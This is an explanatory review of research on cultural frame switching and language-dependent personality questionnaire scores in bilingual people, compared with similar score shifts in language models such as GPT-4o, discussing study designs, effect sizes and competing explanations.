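# Cultural frame switching in bilingual people and language-dependent personality in language models

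## What is cultural frame switching, and why compare language models with bilingual people?

Cultural frame switching is a change in how a person with two cultures interprets things, in response to a cue from one of those cultures, such as its language. Psychologists often use the idea to explain why some bilingual people score differently on a personality questionnaire depending on the language they answer it in. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also answer these questionnaires differently in different languages, and some researchers have applied the same explanation to them.

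In *Hablo Inglés y Español* (2017), Rodríguez-Arauz, Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues asked Mexican-American bilinguals to describe their own personality for fifteen minutes, once in English and once in Spanish, about a week apart. One student wrote in English about her love of learning and the importance of good grades. In Spanish she described herself as a faithful daughter, girlfriend and friend who stays by the people close to her. The two accounts are compatible, but few readers would guess that the same person wrote both. Differences can also appear in questionnaires, which leave less room for choosing a topic. In a 2006 study that Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues summarise, Spanish–English bilinguals rated themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English than in Spanish.

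In *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the same questionnaire in six languages and found many significant differences between its average scores. Both results are puzzling if a personality questionnaire measures something settled. A student's temperament is unlikely to change in a week, and the stored numbers that make up GPT-4o do not change between questions.

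### The fish experiments

Ying-yi Hong, Chi-yue Chiu and T. M. Kung published one of the earliest tests of frame switching in 1997, with students in Hong Kong. Hong Kong was a suitable place for the test because its students could be expected to know both Chinese and Western ways of making sense of events. Most of its people were Chinese, Britain had ruled it for more than 150 years, and English was a common language of education. In 2000, Hong, Michael Morris, Chiu and Verónica Benet-Martínez set out the theory behind such experiments in *Multicultural Minds*.

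The researchers needed a task on which the two cultures differ, so they took one from Morris and Kaiping Peng, who in 1994 had shown students in China and the United States animations of a blue fish moving near a group of other fish. The Chinese students leaned towards external explanations, such as pressure from the group, while the American students leaned towards internal ones, which put the cause in the blue fish itself. The difference disappeared when a circle and a rectangle replaced the fish, which suggested that it concerned social events rather than motion in general.

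In the 1997 experiment, as Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025) describe it in *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, Hong, Chiu and Kung randomly assigned whole classes to one of three sets of pictures: eight American icons, such as Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty; eight Chinese icons, such as the Great Wall and a dragon; or neutral natural scenes, such as clouds. The students then looked at a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and marked a 12-point scale, from confidence that the others were chasing the fish (low) to confidence that it was leading them (high). The average mark was 7.22 after the American pictures, 6.74 after the neutral ones and 6.28 after the Chinese ones. In a further experiment, the students explained the scene in their own words, and 84% of explanations were internal after American pictures, 72% after neutral ones and 52% after Chinese ones.

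Each student saw only one set of pictures, so researchers never observed one person switching frames. The conclusion depends on random assignment. If the groups were alike beforehand, the pictures must account for the gap between them. That assumption is weaker when researchers assign whole classes rather than individuals, because classes may already differ.

Hong and colleagues (2000) explained the effect by treating cultural knowledge as a set of networks of linked ideas. A person can hold two such networks, even where they conflict, because only part of what anyone knows is ready for use at a given moment. Seeing a dragon or the Statue of Liberty makes the ideas connected with it more accessible, and the person then uses those ideas to interpret an ambiguous scene. A cue can't activate ideas in someone who never learned the culture. The activated ideas must also fit the scene. In a 2003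 experiment, Hong and colleagues found the effect only when the leading fish had a different colour from the rest, which made the contrast between individual and group stand out. People who notice the cue, or find it unpleasant, may shift in the opposite direction.

Recent attempts to repeat the fish experiment have produced sharply conflicting results. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales ran six experiments with a total of 2,671 Hong Kong participants, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. None of the six reproduced the effect, although three used the picture with the differently coloured fish and one recruited people aged 30 or over, in case older residents had kept a biculturalism that today's students lack. In the original rating experiment, the American and Chinese picture groups differed by 0.38 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around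 their average. Across the six new experiments, the difference was about 0.04, slightly in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, reported the opposite. Among 107 students in Hong Kong, they found a gap of 1.48 standard deviations, almost four times the original. They also found a large gap among mainland students, but no sign of one among older mainland adults, who were born before the country opened up in 1978. This last result fits the theory, because people with little exposure to Western culture should not respond to its icons.

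The six failed replications deserve more weight because they are much larger and Wang and colleagues did not register their plans beforehand. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales nevertheless doubt that the original finding was a fluke, and think it more likely that Hong Kong has changed. They point to polls in which the share of residents aged 18 to 29 with a broadly Chinese identity fell from 31.6% in 1997 to 8.1% in 2021. They call this explanation speculative, and it is hard to reconcile with the strong effect that Wang and colleagues found in present-day Hong Kong students. The fish experiments remain the clearest illustration of what psychologists mean by frame switching, but they are weak evidence that it happens reliably.

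Those experiments used pictures as the cue, but a study published 36 years before the theory had used language. In *Language and TAT contents in bilinguals*, Ervin-Tripp (1964) gave bilinguals the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), in which a person makes up a story for each of a series of pictures. She compared the stories they told about the same pictures in a French session and an English one. According to The New Republic's *Multilinguals have multiple personalities*, the participants were 64 French adults who had lived in the United States for 12 years on average, and the sessions took place six weeks apart. The English stories contained more female achievement, physical aggression, verbal aggression towards parents and attempts to escape blame, while the French stories contained more domination by elders, guilt and verbal aggression towards peers. Frame switching would produce this pattern,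 but so would a habit of telling the kinds of stories one has heard in each language, or of adjusting to an experimenter who speaks it.

### Bilingual and bicultural

A bilingual person uses two languages, while a bicultural person has absorbed two cultures. The two often go together, but an engineer in Rotterdam may use English every working day without absorbing much British or American culture, and a grandchild of Chinese immigrants to Canada may keep many family customs without speaking Chinese. Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook page *Cultural Switching* also notes that a bicultural identity need not depend on language ability. The page ties frame switching to the language in use, whereas the theory of Hong and colleagues is broader and allows a picture, such as one of a dragon, to trigger a switch.

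The difference matters because the theory predicts a language effect (a difference in scores between two languages, whatever its cause) only in people who have the second culture as well as the second language. David Luna, Torsten Ringberg and Laura Peracchio studied bilingual Hispanic women who identified to varying degrees with Latino and Anglo culture. The news release *Are you a different person when you speak a different language?* (2008) describes significant shifts in self-perception among the women who took part in both cultures.

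The distinction between knowing several languages and having absorbed several cultures is hard to apply to a language model. GPT-4o can clearly handle many languages, but it is harder to say what it would mean for a model to have absorbed a culture. Amidei and colleagues introduce frame switching by treating multilingual people as an example of multicultural people, so they don't address this question.

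### What a shift in personality scores means

Most of the human research uses the Big Five, a model that describes personality along five traits. Extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers warmth and cooperation, and conscientiousness covers order and persistence. Neuroticism is a tendency towards worry and low mood, and openness is an interest in new ideas and experiences. In a typical questionnaire, the respondent rates short statements, such as "I am talkative", from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The researcher reverses the ratings for statements that describe the opposite of a trait, such as "I am quiet" for extraversion, and then averages the ratings for each trait to get its score.

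This is self-report, so the scores depend on people's modesty and how they use a rating scale, as well as on how they behave. A lower score in Spanish could mean that someone feels less outgoing when using Spanish, or that they are more hesitant to describe themselves as outgoing in it.

Psychologists call a change in a group's average score between two test languages a mean-level shift. Suppose that three bilinguals, Ana, Bruno and Carla, have extraversion scores of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0 in English, and 3.8, 2.8 and 1.8 in Spanish. The average falls from 3.0 to 2.8, but their rank order stays the same, with Ana the most extraverted and Carla the least, and the questionnaire still distinguishes them in either language. Suppose instead that Ana scores 1.8 in Spanish and Carla 3.8. The average again falls from 3.0 to 2.8, but the rank order is reversed, so a high score in English no longer indicates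 a high score in Spanish. The phrase "two personalities" fits this second case far better than the first, but the average alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

The effect size, written *d*, expresses the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the scores:

*d* = (average in language A − average in language B) / pooled standard deviation

For two sets of scores of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations. In the example, each set has a standard deviation of 1, so *d* = 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a score drawn at random from the English set is higher than one drawn from the Spanish set about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the sets did not differ. Some studies divide instead by the standard deviation of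 the changes in people's scores. This can give a much larger effect size when everyone's score changes by a similar amount, so effect sizes are comparable only when researchers computed them the same way.

### How a language model takes a questionnaire

A language model is first trained to predict text. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next in a very large body of writing. Text in different languages comes largely from different populations, so a model can pick up their opinions and manners along with their grammar. Developers then use post-training to make the model behave like an assistant. They show it examples of good replies and reward it for replies that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Both stages can affect the model's answers to a personality questionnaire.

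To administer the questionnaire, a researcher writes a prompt that contains an instruction ("answer with a number from 1 to 5"), one or more items and sometimes the meaning of each number. The instruction and the items can be in different languages. Amidei and colleagues kept their instructions in English because GPT-4o then stuck more closely to the yes-or-no format that their questionnaire required. The model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely continuation. Answers hardly vary at temperatures near zero and follow the model's own probabilities at 1. The researcher repeats the procedure, scores each run as a completed questionnaire and compares the average scores between languages. Amidei and colleagues used 100 runs for each version, at a temperature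 of 1.

Suppose that, for one English item, a model gives a probability of 70% to the answer "4" and 30% to "3". Its average answer over many separate runs will be close to 3.7. If the probabilities for the Spanish item are 50% and 50%, the average will be close to 3.5. The language effect is then 0.2 points. Repeated runs only estimate this effect, and a researcher with access to the probabilities could calculate it without sampling any answers.

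For this reason, 100 runs of one model are more like one person answering the same form 100 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, than like 100 people. The runs share the same internal numbers and prompt, so the spread of their scores reflects random draws rather than differences in temperament and history, as it would among people.

If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, a difference of about 0.14 points between languages is statistically significant by the usual test with 100 runs per language. With 10,000 runs per language, a difference of about 0.014 points is significant. Significance here shows that this model's average differs between these two prompts. It doesn't show that the difference would hold for other models or for slightly reworded items.

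Effect sizes are also hard to compare between people and models. The three bilinguals in the earlier example shifted by 0.2 points, which gave a *d* of 0.2. A model that shifts by the same 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 between runs, has a *d* of 2. Rank order has no direct equivalent across runs of a model, because an English run and a Spanish run can't be matched as the same individual. A researcher could instead rank several models, or several characters that one model plays, and check whether the order stays the same when the language changes.

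### Two claims in one comparison

Amidei and colleagues believe they were the first to use cultural frame switching to study how closely models match people when the language changes. The comparison involves two claims. The first is that models' personality scores shift with language in a way similar to people's. The second is that they shift because the language makes cultural knowledge accessible, which is the explanation Hong and colleagues proposed for people.

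To support the claim about scores, researchers would have to find that models' and bilinguals' scores shift in the same direction and by a similar number of points, on the same traits and between the same languages. Even a close match would not show why the scores shift, because a translated item may be slightly stronger or weaker than the original, and a model may give higher numbers in one language whatever the item.

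The claim about cause needs different evidence. If cultural knowledge is responsible, cues other than language should move a model's answers in the same direction, as the icons were meant to do in Hong Kong. A model that learned a language from text containing little of the associated culture should shift less, just as, under the theory, people who never absorbed the second culture should not respond. People and models could also share the mechanism but have different scores, because post-training may have changed how a model describes itself more in one language than in another.

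## Do bilingual people score differently when the test language changes?

Most research on this question builds on four linked studies by Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and colleagues (2006) in *Do bilinguals have two personalities?* In the first, they measured how English speakers in the United States differ in personality from Spanish speakers in Mexico. In the other three, they gave bilinguals the same questionnaire in both languages to see whether their scores differed between languages in the same direction as the two groups' scores had.

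### Predictions from monolinguals

Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues predicted the direction of any differences before comparing bilinguals' scores in the two languages, because researchers can nearly always think of a cultural reason for a difference after finding it. They based their predictions on the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). According to Mixing Memory's *Bilingualism = Multiple Personality Disorder?* (2006), a blog post about the research, 168,451 people in the United States completed it in English and 1,031 people in Mexico completed it in Spanish. The Americans scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and the Mexicans scored higher on neuroticism. If a language brings its culture to mind, bilinguals should score higher on the first four traits and lower on neuroticism in English than in Spanish.

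The five differences between the countries were all statistically significant, but they were small. With so many respondents, a gap of about 0.06 of a standard deviation is enough for significance. The respondents had also chosen to take a personality test on a website, and the Mexicans who did that before 2006 were hardly representative of the country. With gaps this small, a modest difference in who chose to respond could reverse the direction of a prediction.

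Mexicans described themselves as less extraverted, even though Latin American cultures value warmth and company. *Bilingüismo Tardío y Personalidad en Adultos Argentinos y Estadounidenses* (Heidenreich and Lemos, 2025) relays an explanation from the 2006 study. Extraversion items mostly measure assertiveness, which individualist cultures such as that of the United States encourage, while Latin American cultures value emotional expressiveness more. The lower Mexican score for agreeableness is harder to explain this way, and members of the 2006 team later returned to it in a study of *simpatía*, the Latin American ideal of being pleasant company.

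### The three bilingual samples

The bilingual samples totaled 225 people according to Scientific American, or 249 according to Mixing Memory. All of them were fluent in English and Spanish and were using both at the time, as Jarrett (2006) notes in *Change your personality, learn a new language*. Each person took part in one session per language. Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues report that in each session the researchers interviewed participants and then gave them the BFI, both in that session's language.

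*Bilingualism and Personality Shifts* (Rezapour and Zanjirani, 2020) summarises the samples, which differed in place and method. Bilinguals in Austin, Texas, filled in paper forms in a laboratory. A second group, some in the United States and some in Mexico, answered twice by telephone. A third group, in San Francisco, completed the BFI and translated some paragraphs.

As predicted, people in all three samples scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in English than in Spanish. Neuroticism was slightly lower in English, also as predicted, but Mixing Memory reports that the difference was not significant. Openness differed slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction, but this difference was not significant either.

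Participants were interviewed before they filled in the form, so the cue was stronger than a change in the printed language, and it involved another person. A woman who has just spoken Spanish with an interviewer may describe herself in the way she thinks that interviewer would find proper, and the researchers would count the result as an effect of language.

Chance is unlikely to explain the same result in three samples, but a faulty translation could, because all three took the same English and Spanish versions of the BFI. If the Spanish word for "talkative" were slightly stronger than the English one, people would hesitate more before agreeing that it describes them. Mexicans would then score lower than Americans on extraversion, and every group of bilinguals would score lower in Spanish than in English, even with no difference in personality. Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues took this match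 between monolinguals and bilinguals as evidence of frame switching.

Mixing Memory argues that, given the match, anyone who blames translation has to show why errors would produce that particular pattern. This is too generous to the study, because the same translation error would affect both comparisons, and that would be enough to explain the pattern.

Jarrett reports that the researchers checked for translation effects directly and found that they accounted for none of the three shifts. Differences on individual items were minimal, according to Mixing Memory, which counts against the idea that one or two badly translated items produced the whole effect. *Los Cinco Grandes Across Cultures and Ethnic Groups* (Benet-Martínez and John, 1998) had also compared the Spanish and English versions in two samples of bilingual Hispanics. A slight change of tone across many items is harder to rule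 out, because when bilinguals answer two versions of an item differently, we can't tell from their answers alone whether the wording or the self-description has changed.

Americans scored higher on Openness than Mexicans, but bilinguals did not score higher on it in English. This is some evidence that poor translation did not create the gap between the countries, because it should have produced the same gap in the bilinguals' scores.

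### How much people changed

Ramírez-Esparza told Scientific American that the changes were "modest". Mixing Memory reports that people's English and Spanish scores correlated at 0.8, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that in about 80% of pairs of participants, the person who scores higher in English also scores higher in Spanish. Some of the other pairs would change order even if both tests were in English, because people rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice.

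Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues also wrote, in a passage that Jarrett quotes, that "an extravert does not suddenly become an introvert as she switches languages". She becomes somewhat more extraverted in English but keeps her rank in the group, as Ana, Bruno and Carla did when each scored 0.2 points lower in Spanish. The "two personalities" in the paper's title are therefore the same people's average scores in two languages, which differ slightly.

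A cultural frame that affects everyone alike would shift the averages but preserve the rank order, and so would an item that is slightly harder to agree with in Spanish. The preserved rank order therefore doesn't explain why the averages moved.

Bilinguals often feel that they change more than the test scores suggest. Rezapour and Zanjirani cite a study by Aneta Pavlenko in which 65% of 1,039 bilinguals said they sometimes felt like a different person when they used their different languages. This is compatible with a small shift on the BFI, because people may notice that they use different words, feel emotions differently or spend time with different people in each language, and the BFI measures little of that.

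### Two studies in which English always came second

Rezapour and Zanjirani found much larger shifts in 60 Persian–English bilinguals living in the United States. They had started learning English in the first year of primary school in Iran and emigrated later. They took the BFI online in Persian, then in English one to two weeks later. In English they scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and openness, and lower on neuroticism. The published averages and standard deviations give a *d* of about 0.7 for extraversion, 0.6 for agreeableness, 0.8 for openness and −0.9 for neuroticism, which are medium to large effects by psychologists' usual standards.

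Conscientiousness scores did not differ significantly between the languages, probably because of how Rezapour and Zanjirani analyzed them. They treated the 60 Persian forms and the 60 English forms as if 120 different people had filled them in, which discards the information about how each person changed and makes a real difference harder to detect. The average was 0.9 points lower in English, on a scale from 9 to 45. A test comparing each person's two scores would find that drop significant if those scores had a correlation above about 0.4, and in the 2006 study the correlation was twice that. The Persian–English bilinguals may well have described themselves as less conscientious in English, unlike the Spanish–English bilinguals, who described themselves as more conscientious in English.

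A more serious weakness is that everyone answered in Persian first, so the effect of English can't be separated from other differences between a first and a second attempt, such as familiarity with the items. The participants had also read an explanation of the study's aim, so they could guess that the researchers were looking for a change. Rezapour and Zanjirani suspect that people who emigrate and then volunteer for an online survey, as these participants did, tend to be more extraverted and open than average. Nobody tested the participants' English, which may have varied.

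Rezapour and Zanjirani had no monolingual comparison group and relied on earlier research to claim that the English answers were closer to those of Western respondents. That research is consistent with their results for extraversion, openness and neuroticism, but not for agreeableness. They regard agreeableness as typical of collectivist cultures such as Iran's, yet their participants were more agreeable in English. They suggest that people with an independent view of themselves can also adjust to others. That may be true, but if the theory can explain higher and lower agreeableness equally well, neither result supports it.

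Participants also took the English test second in the one Big Five study that found no shift. For *Is personality reflected in the gestures of second language speakers?* (2024), Lopez-Ozieblo studied hand gestures among Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong and measured their personalities with a Chinese version of the BFI. To check whether the choice of language mattered, Lopez-Ozieblo asked them to complete the English version about 18 months later, and 39 of the 61 participants did. None of the five traits differed significantly, and the effect sizes were low.

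This is weak evidence against a language effect, because 39 people are too few to reveal a small one reliably. If the true shift had a *d* of 0.2 and people's scores in the two languages correlated at 0.8, as in 2006, a sample of this size would detect the shift only about half the time. If 18 months reduced the correlation to 0.6, the chance would fall to just over a quarter. The participants were about 21 on average at the start, and young adults can change over 18 months, which could hide a language effect as easily as create the appearance of one. Lopez-Ozieblo also describes them as not fully bilingual, although their spoken English was advanced on average. However, a 2010 study of Chinese–English bilinguals by Sylvia Chen and Michael Bond found higher extraversion and openness and lower neuroticism in English, according to Rezapour and Zanjirani.

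### Late learners and a random order

To control for order, Heidenreich and Lemos randomly chose which language each person would answer in first, then gave them the questionnaire in the other language two weeks later. The 131 participants, 72 Argentines and 59 Americans, had all learned their second language after the age of about 10 to 12. The researchers recruited them by asking early participants to suggest others. They used the NEO PI-R, a longer Big Five questionnaire with 240 items, which divides each trait into six narrower facets. In English, participants scored higher on neuroticism and extraversion and slightly lower on openness. Agreeableness and conscientiousness did not differ significantly.

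However, the published figures for neuroticism and extraversion are inconsistent. A trait score on the NEO PI-R is the sum of six facet scores, so the average trait score must equal the sum of the average facet scores. On the English forms it does for both traits, apart from rounding. On the Spanish forms, the average neuroticism facet scores add up to 138.9, but Heidenreich and Lemos report an average trait score of 133.0. The average extraversion facet scores add up to 149.3, but the reported trait average is 142.8. If the facet figures are right, the Spanish standard deviation for extraversion is also wrong, because it is larger than the sum of the six facets' standard deviations, which is mathematically impossible.

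If the error lies in the totals, the gap between the languages would shrink from about 8 points on each trait to about 2 for neuroticism and less than 2 for extraversion. For neuroticism, *d* would fall from about 0.35 to about 0.1. Scores on both traits would still be higher in English, but it is unclear whether either difference would remain significant.

Two facets of extraversion also moved in opposite directions. Participants described themselves as warmer in English (an average of 27.2, against 25.8 in Spanish) but more active in Spanish (25.0, against 24.3 in English), so calling them "more extraverted in English" is incomplete. The difference in openness came mainly from the fantasy facet, which averaged 27.1 in Spanish and 25.1 in English.

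The comparison between Argentines and Americans is more informative because it tests whether people answer one way in their native language and another in a foreign one, which may feel more distant. If so, the two groups should shift in opposite directions between Spanish and English, since each group's native language is the other's foreign one. Heidenreich and Lemos found no significant difference between the groups' shifts, but with 72 and 59 people they could have missed a moderate one.

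Veltkamp and colleagues reported in 2013 that people fluent in German and Spanish also answer a Big Five questionnaire differently in each language. Heidenreich and Lemos take that study and their own as evidence that language effects also occur in people who did not grow up with two languages and two cultures. They selected participants by fluency and the age at which they learned the second language, but not by how far they had absorbed the second culture. Their results can therefore show a language effect in late bilinguals, but not that the effect is cultural frame switching.

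### Cultural identity and everyday use of English

*Language Dominance and Cultural Identity Predict Variation in Self-Reported Personality* (2024) reports on 133 Hispanic/Latino bilinguals who completed the BFI in separate English and Spanish conditions. They also answered questions about how they used each language and how strongly they identified with US and Hispanic culture. They scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness in English, as in the 2006 research. But they also scored higher on neuroticism in English, the opposite of the 2006 prediction. People reported more extraversion in their dominant language, whether that was English or Spanish.

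If English made people answer as their American selves, its effects should have matched those of a stronger US identity more closely than they did. Participants reported more neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness in English, but only conscientiousness was also higher among those who identified more with US culture. Within each language, those who identified more with US culture reported less neuroticism, and those who identified more with Hispanic culture reported more agreeableness.

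A larger study with Bulgarian–English bilinguals found hardly any effect of language. For *Language Matters* (2025), 236 people who had used English daily for at least two years completed four questionnaires in both languages, in random order and in a single session. Between the two sets, they listened to a favourite piece of music and chose a picture to go with it, which was meant to make them less likely to repeat their earlier answers. The questionnaires measured difficulties in personality rather than the Big Five, but some of the scales are similar to Big Five traits. For example, negative affectivity resembles high neuroticism, and detachment resembles low extraversion.

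Neither of those two scales differed significantly between the languages. Across the four questionnaires, 3 of 11 comparisons were significant, and only one would remain significant under the strictest common correction for multiple tests. On the psychoticism scale, which covers odd beliefs and experiences and runs from 0 to 3, people scored 0.08 points higher in Bulgarian.

People may still have remembered their earlier answers after a short musical break, and anyone who did would tend to give similar ones again. Participants also qualified through their use of English rather than any attachment to an English-speaking culture, so the theory of frame switching may not predict much change in them.

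### Which findings recur

The table compares Big Five scores in English with scores in the other language. "No clear difference" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Study | Participants | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues | 225 Spanish–English | Higher | Higher | Higher | No clear difference (slightly lower) | No clear difference |
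| Rezapour and Zanjirani | 60 Persian–English | Higher | Higher | No clear difference (slightly lower) | Lower | Higher |
| Heidenreich and Lemos | 131 Spanish–English, late learners | Higher (figures inconsistent) | No clear difference | No clear difference | Higher (figures inconsistent) | Lower |
| *Language Dominance and Cultural Identity Predict Variation in Self-Reported Personality* | 133 Spanish–English | Higher in the dominant language | Higher | Higher | Higher | No difference reported |
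| Lopez-Ozieblo | 39 Cantonese–English | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The results were most consistent for agreeableness, which was higher in English in three of the five studies and significantly lower in none. Extraversion was also higher in English in three, but one of those results is based on the inconsistent figures, and in the 2024 study the direction depended on the person's dominant language. Conscientiousness was higher in English only in the 2006 and 2024 studies, which both used the BFI with Spanish–English bilinguals.

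None of the four later studies reproduced all three shifts from the 2006 study. Heidenreich and Lemos describe their findings as broadly in agreement with it, but they found the same shift in only one of the three traits, extraversion.

The effects of language on openness and neuroticism differed in direction between studies. Openness was higher in English among the Persian–English bilinguals but lower in English among the Argentines and Americans. They spoke different languages from the Persian–English group and took a different questionnaire, so the contrast has several possible explanations. The reversal in neuroticism is harder to reconcile with a stable effect of English, because the 2006 and 2024 studies used the same languages and questionnaire. Neuroticism was slightly lower in English in 2006 and significantly higher in 2024.

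Published studies probably overstate how often people's scores shift with the test language, because researchers who set out to study bilingual personality have less to report if they find no difference. The one null result in the table comes from a side check in a paper about gestures. Most of the samples are also small, and none represents bilinguals in general. Participants were often students, volunteers or acquaintances of earlier participants.

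There appears to be no meta-analysis that pools the effects of test language on Big Five scores, and no preregistered replication of the 2006 study. Such a replication matters because the fish effect disappeared in the one Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales ran. The questionnaire studies have an advantage over the fish experiments because researchers measure the same person in both languages. On the present evidence, it is reasonable to expect small differences between a bilingual group's average scores in two languages, but hard to predict their direction for any trait except perhaps agreeableness and extraversion.

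## Is the shift in people caused by culture or by something else?

A language effect on personality scores could come from a bilingual person's two cultures, from using a second language, or from the questionnaire. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations. Their predictions differ about whose scores should shift and in which direction, so the evidence can rule out some of them for some traits.

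### Six explanations

Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues favoured cultural frame switching as the explanation for the shift. If they are right, a bicultural woman who describes herself differently in Spanish and English is sincere in both languages.

She may instead see herself the same way in both languages and adjust her answers to the people she expects to read them. In that case, a new audience should change her answers even when the language stays the same. Scientific American describes research by Chen and Bond in which observers rated Hong Kong students as more extraverted, assertive, helpful and open to new experiences when they talked to a white interviewer than to a Chinese one, in both English and Cantonese. Language also mattered, as the students came across as more assertive, extraverted and open in English. However, these were conversations, and the audience is less obvious when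 someone fills in a form alone.

*Two Languages, One Self* (Combee, 2024) describes the linguist François Grosjean's argument that the apparent change of personality is due to a change of situation. Someone who speaks Spanish with grandparents and English with colleagues will behave differently in the two languages, but a monolingual also behaves differently with the two groups.

A third possibility is that the language changes whom people compare themselves with. The item "I am talkative" names no comparison group, so a woman may compare herself with her Mexican relatives when she reads it in Spanish and with her American classmates when she reads it in English. If she thinks Americans are more outgoing than Mexicans, she should seem quieter to herself in English, which is the opposite of what frame switching predicts. If she thinks Mexicans are more outgoing, her extraversion score should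 be higher in English, as it was for bilinguals in the 2006 study. Researchers would therefore have to measure people's stereotypes before they could predict the direction of the shift.

The fourth explanation is the effect of using a second language. Someone who has to search for words in English may feel less talkative in it. A second language can also feel emotionally remote. In *Bicultural bilinguals*, Purpuri and colleagues review research on this foreign-language effect, in which people react less emotionally in a foreign language, take more risks and judge dishonesty less harshly. They also cite evidence that people recount a memory in more detail, and with more emotion, in the language in which they lived it. A person deciding whether "I worry a lot" is true of her may therefore recall more vivid worries in her native language, but she may find it easier to admit to worrying in a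 foreign one. Emotional distance could therefore raise or lower neuroticism scores.

Both effects should fade as people master the language. In *Meanness trumps language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues found no foreign-language effect on moral choices in highly proficient Catalan–Spanish bilinguals who had learned both languages early. Emotional distance is therefore a weak explanation for shifts in people who have been fluent in two languages since childhood.

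A fifth explanation is the anchor contraction effect, which De Langhe and colleagues proposed in 2011. According to *Interpreting Foreign Smiles* (Frances, Pueyo and colleagues, 2020), people report more extreme emotions when the words at the ends of a rating scale are in a foreign language. The foreign words feel weaker than their native equivalents, so a given emotion seems closer to the end of the scale.

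Suppose that the same thing happens to "agree strongly" and "disagree strongly" on a five-point personality scale, and that ratings move 10% further from the midpoint in the foreign language:

foreign-language score = 3 + 1.1 × (native-language score − 3)

An average agreeableness score of 4.0 would rise to 4.1, while an average neuroticism score of 2.5 would fall to 2.45. People tend to describe themselves as agreeable, conscientious and fairly calm, so this effect could look like a more attractive personality in the foreign language. It would preserve the rank order but make the standard deviation 10% larger, which would not happen if everyone's score rose by the same amount.

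Frances and colleagues tested whether language affects ratings in two experiments with 84 and 130 native Spanish speakers. Participants rated how happy or sad faces looked, half of them in English. Ratings in English were no happier or sadder overall, and the gap between happy and sad faces was no wider, although anchor contraction would widen it. But participants were judging other people's expressions, and De Langhe and colleagues' explanation concerns people's reports of their own emotions.

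Finally, translated items may not mean exactly the same thing as the originals. *Psychometric properties of the Brazilian version of the Big Five Inventory* lists the English items with their Portuguese translations and back-translations into English. In the back-translation, "Is talkative" became "likes to talk" and "is communicative", with a note that "is communicative" means being a good communicator. "Tends to find fault with others" became "tends to be critical of others". Many people would rather call themselves good communicators than talkative, and being critical sounds less petty than finding fault.

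Psychologists check for this problem by modelling the answer to each item:

rating = *a* + *b* × trait level + error

Here *b* is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and *a* is the rating expected at a trait level of zero. If *b* is the same in two groups, the item has metric invariance. If *a* is the same as well, it has scalar invariance. Comparing averages requires both, because an item with a higher *a* in English produces higher English scores at every level of the trait. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such checks, reports metric invariance for the Big Five Inventory across 31 countries for every trait except neuroticism. That result supports comparing how the other four traits relate to one another or to other measures, but does not establish that the countries' averages are comparable.

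The table sets out how the explanations differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | Must the person have absorbed the second culture? | Should native speakers of the two languages shift in opposite directions? | Should a cultural cue or a new audience matter when the language stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural frame | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected audience | No, but they must know what it expects | No | Yes |
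| Different comparison group | No, but they must have a picture of it | No | Yes, if it changes the comparison |
| Weaker command or emotional distance | No | Yes | No |
| Anchor contraction | No | Yes | No |
| Unequal items | No | No | No |

Veltkamp and colleagues, as Combee describes their work, found that people scored higher on neuroticism and extraversion and lower on agreeableness in Spanish than in German, whatever their first language. Heidenreich and Lemos found no significant difference between the shifts of Argentines and Americans. Both results count against weaker command of the second language, emotional distance and anchor contraction as the main cause, because these would make native speakers of the two languages shift in opposite directions. Veltkamp and colleagues concluded that people acquire new cultural frames when they learn a language, even late in life, but questionnaire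 items that aren't equivalent across the two languages would produce the same result.

### An imagined job interview

Dylman and Zakrisson (2023) tried to separate language from culture. In *The effect of language and cultural context on decision making and personality*, Dylman describes how they asked native Swedish speakers to imagine going to a job interview at a Swedish or American company. The description was in Swedish or English, making four combinations. Participants then completed a Big Five questionnaire in the language of the description. According to Combee, the participants had learned English in Sweden and counted as bilingual but not bicultural.

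This design yields three results for each trait. The language effect is the difference between English and Swedish scores, averaged over the two companies. The culture effect is the difference between the American and Swedish companies, averaged over the two languages. The interaction is how much the language effect depends on the company. For example, if extraversion averaged 3.4 in Swedish and 3.6 in English at both companies, the language effect would be 0.2, and the culture effect and the interaction would both be zero. If English and the American company both activated an American frame, both should move scores in the same direction.

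Combee reports that in Dylman's experiment, language had a significant effect on extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness, while culture had none, and the two did not interact. Extraversion was higher in English. Neuroticism was affected by culture but not by language. Combee calls neuroticism the only trait without a language effect but does not list openness among the traits that had one, so the result for openness is unclear. Chapman (2025), in *Bilingualism and Personality*, says the same experiment found effects of both language and culture, which is true if the effect on neuroticism counts. Dylman concludes that separate processes may affect different traits.

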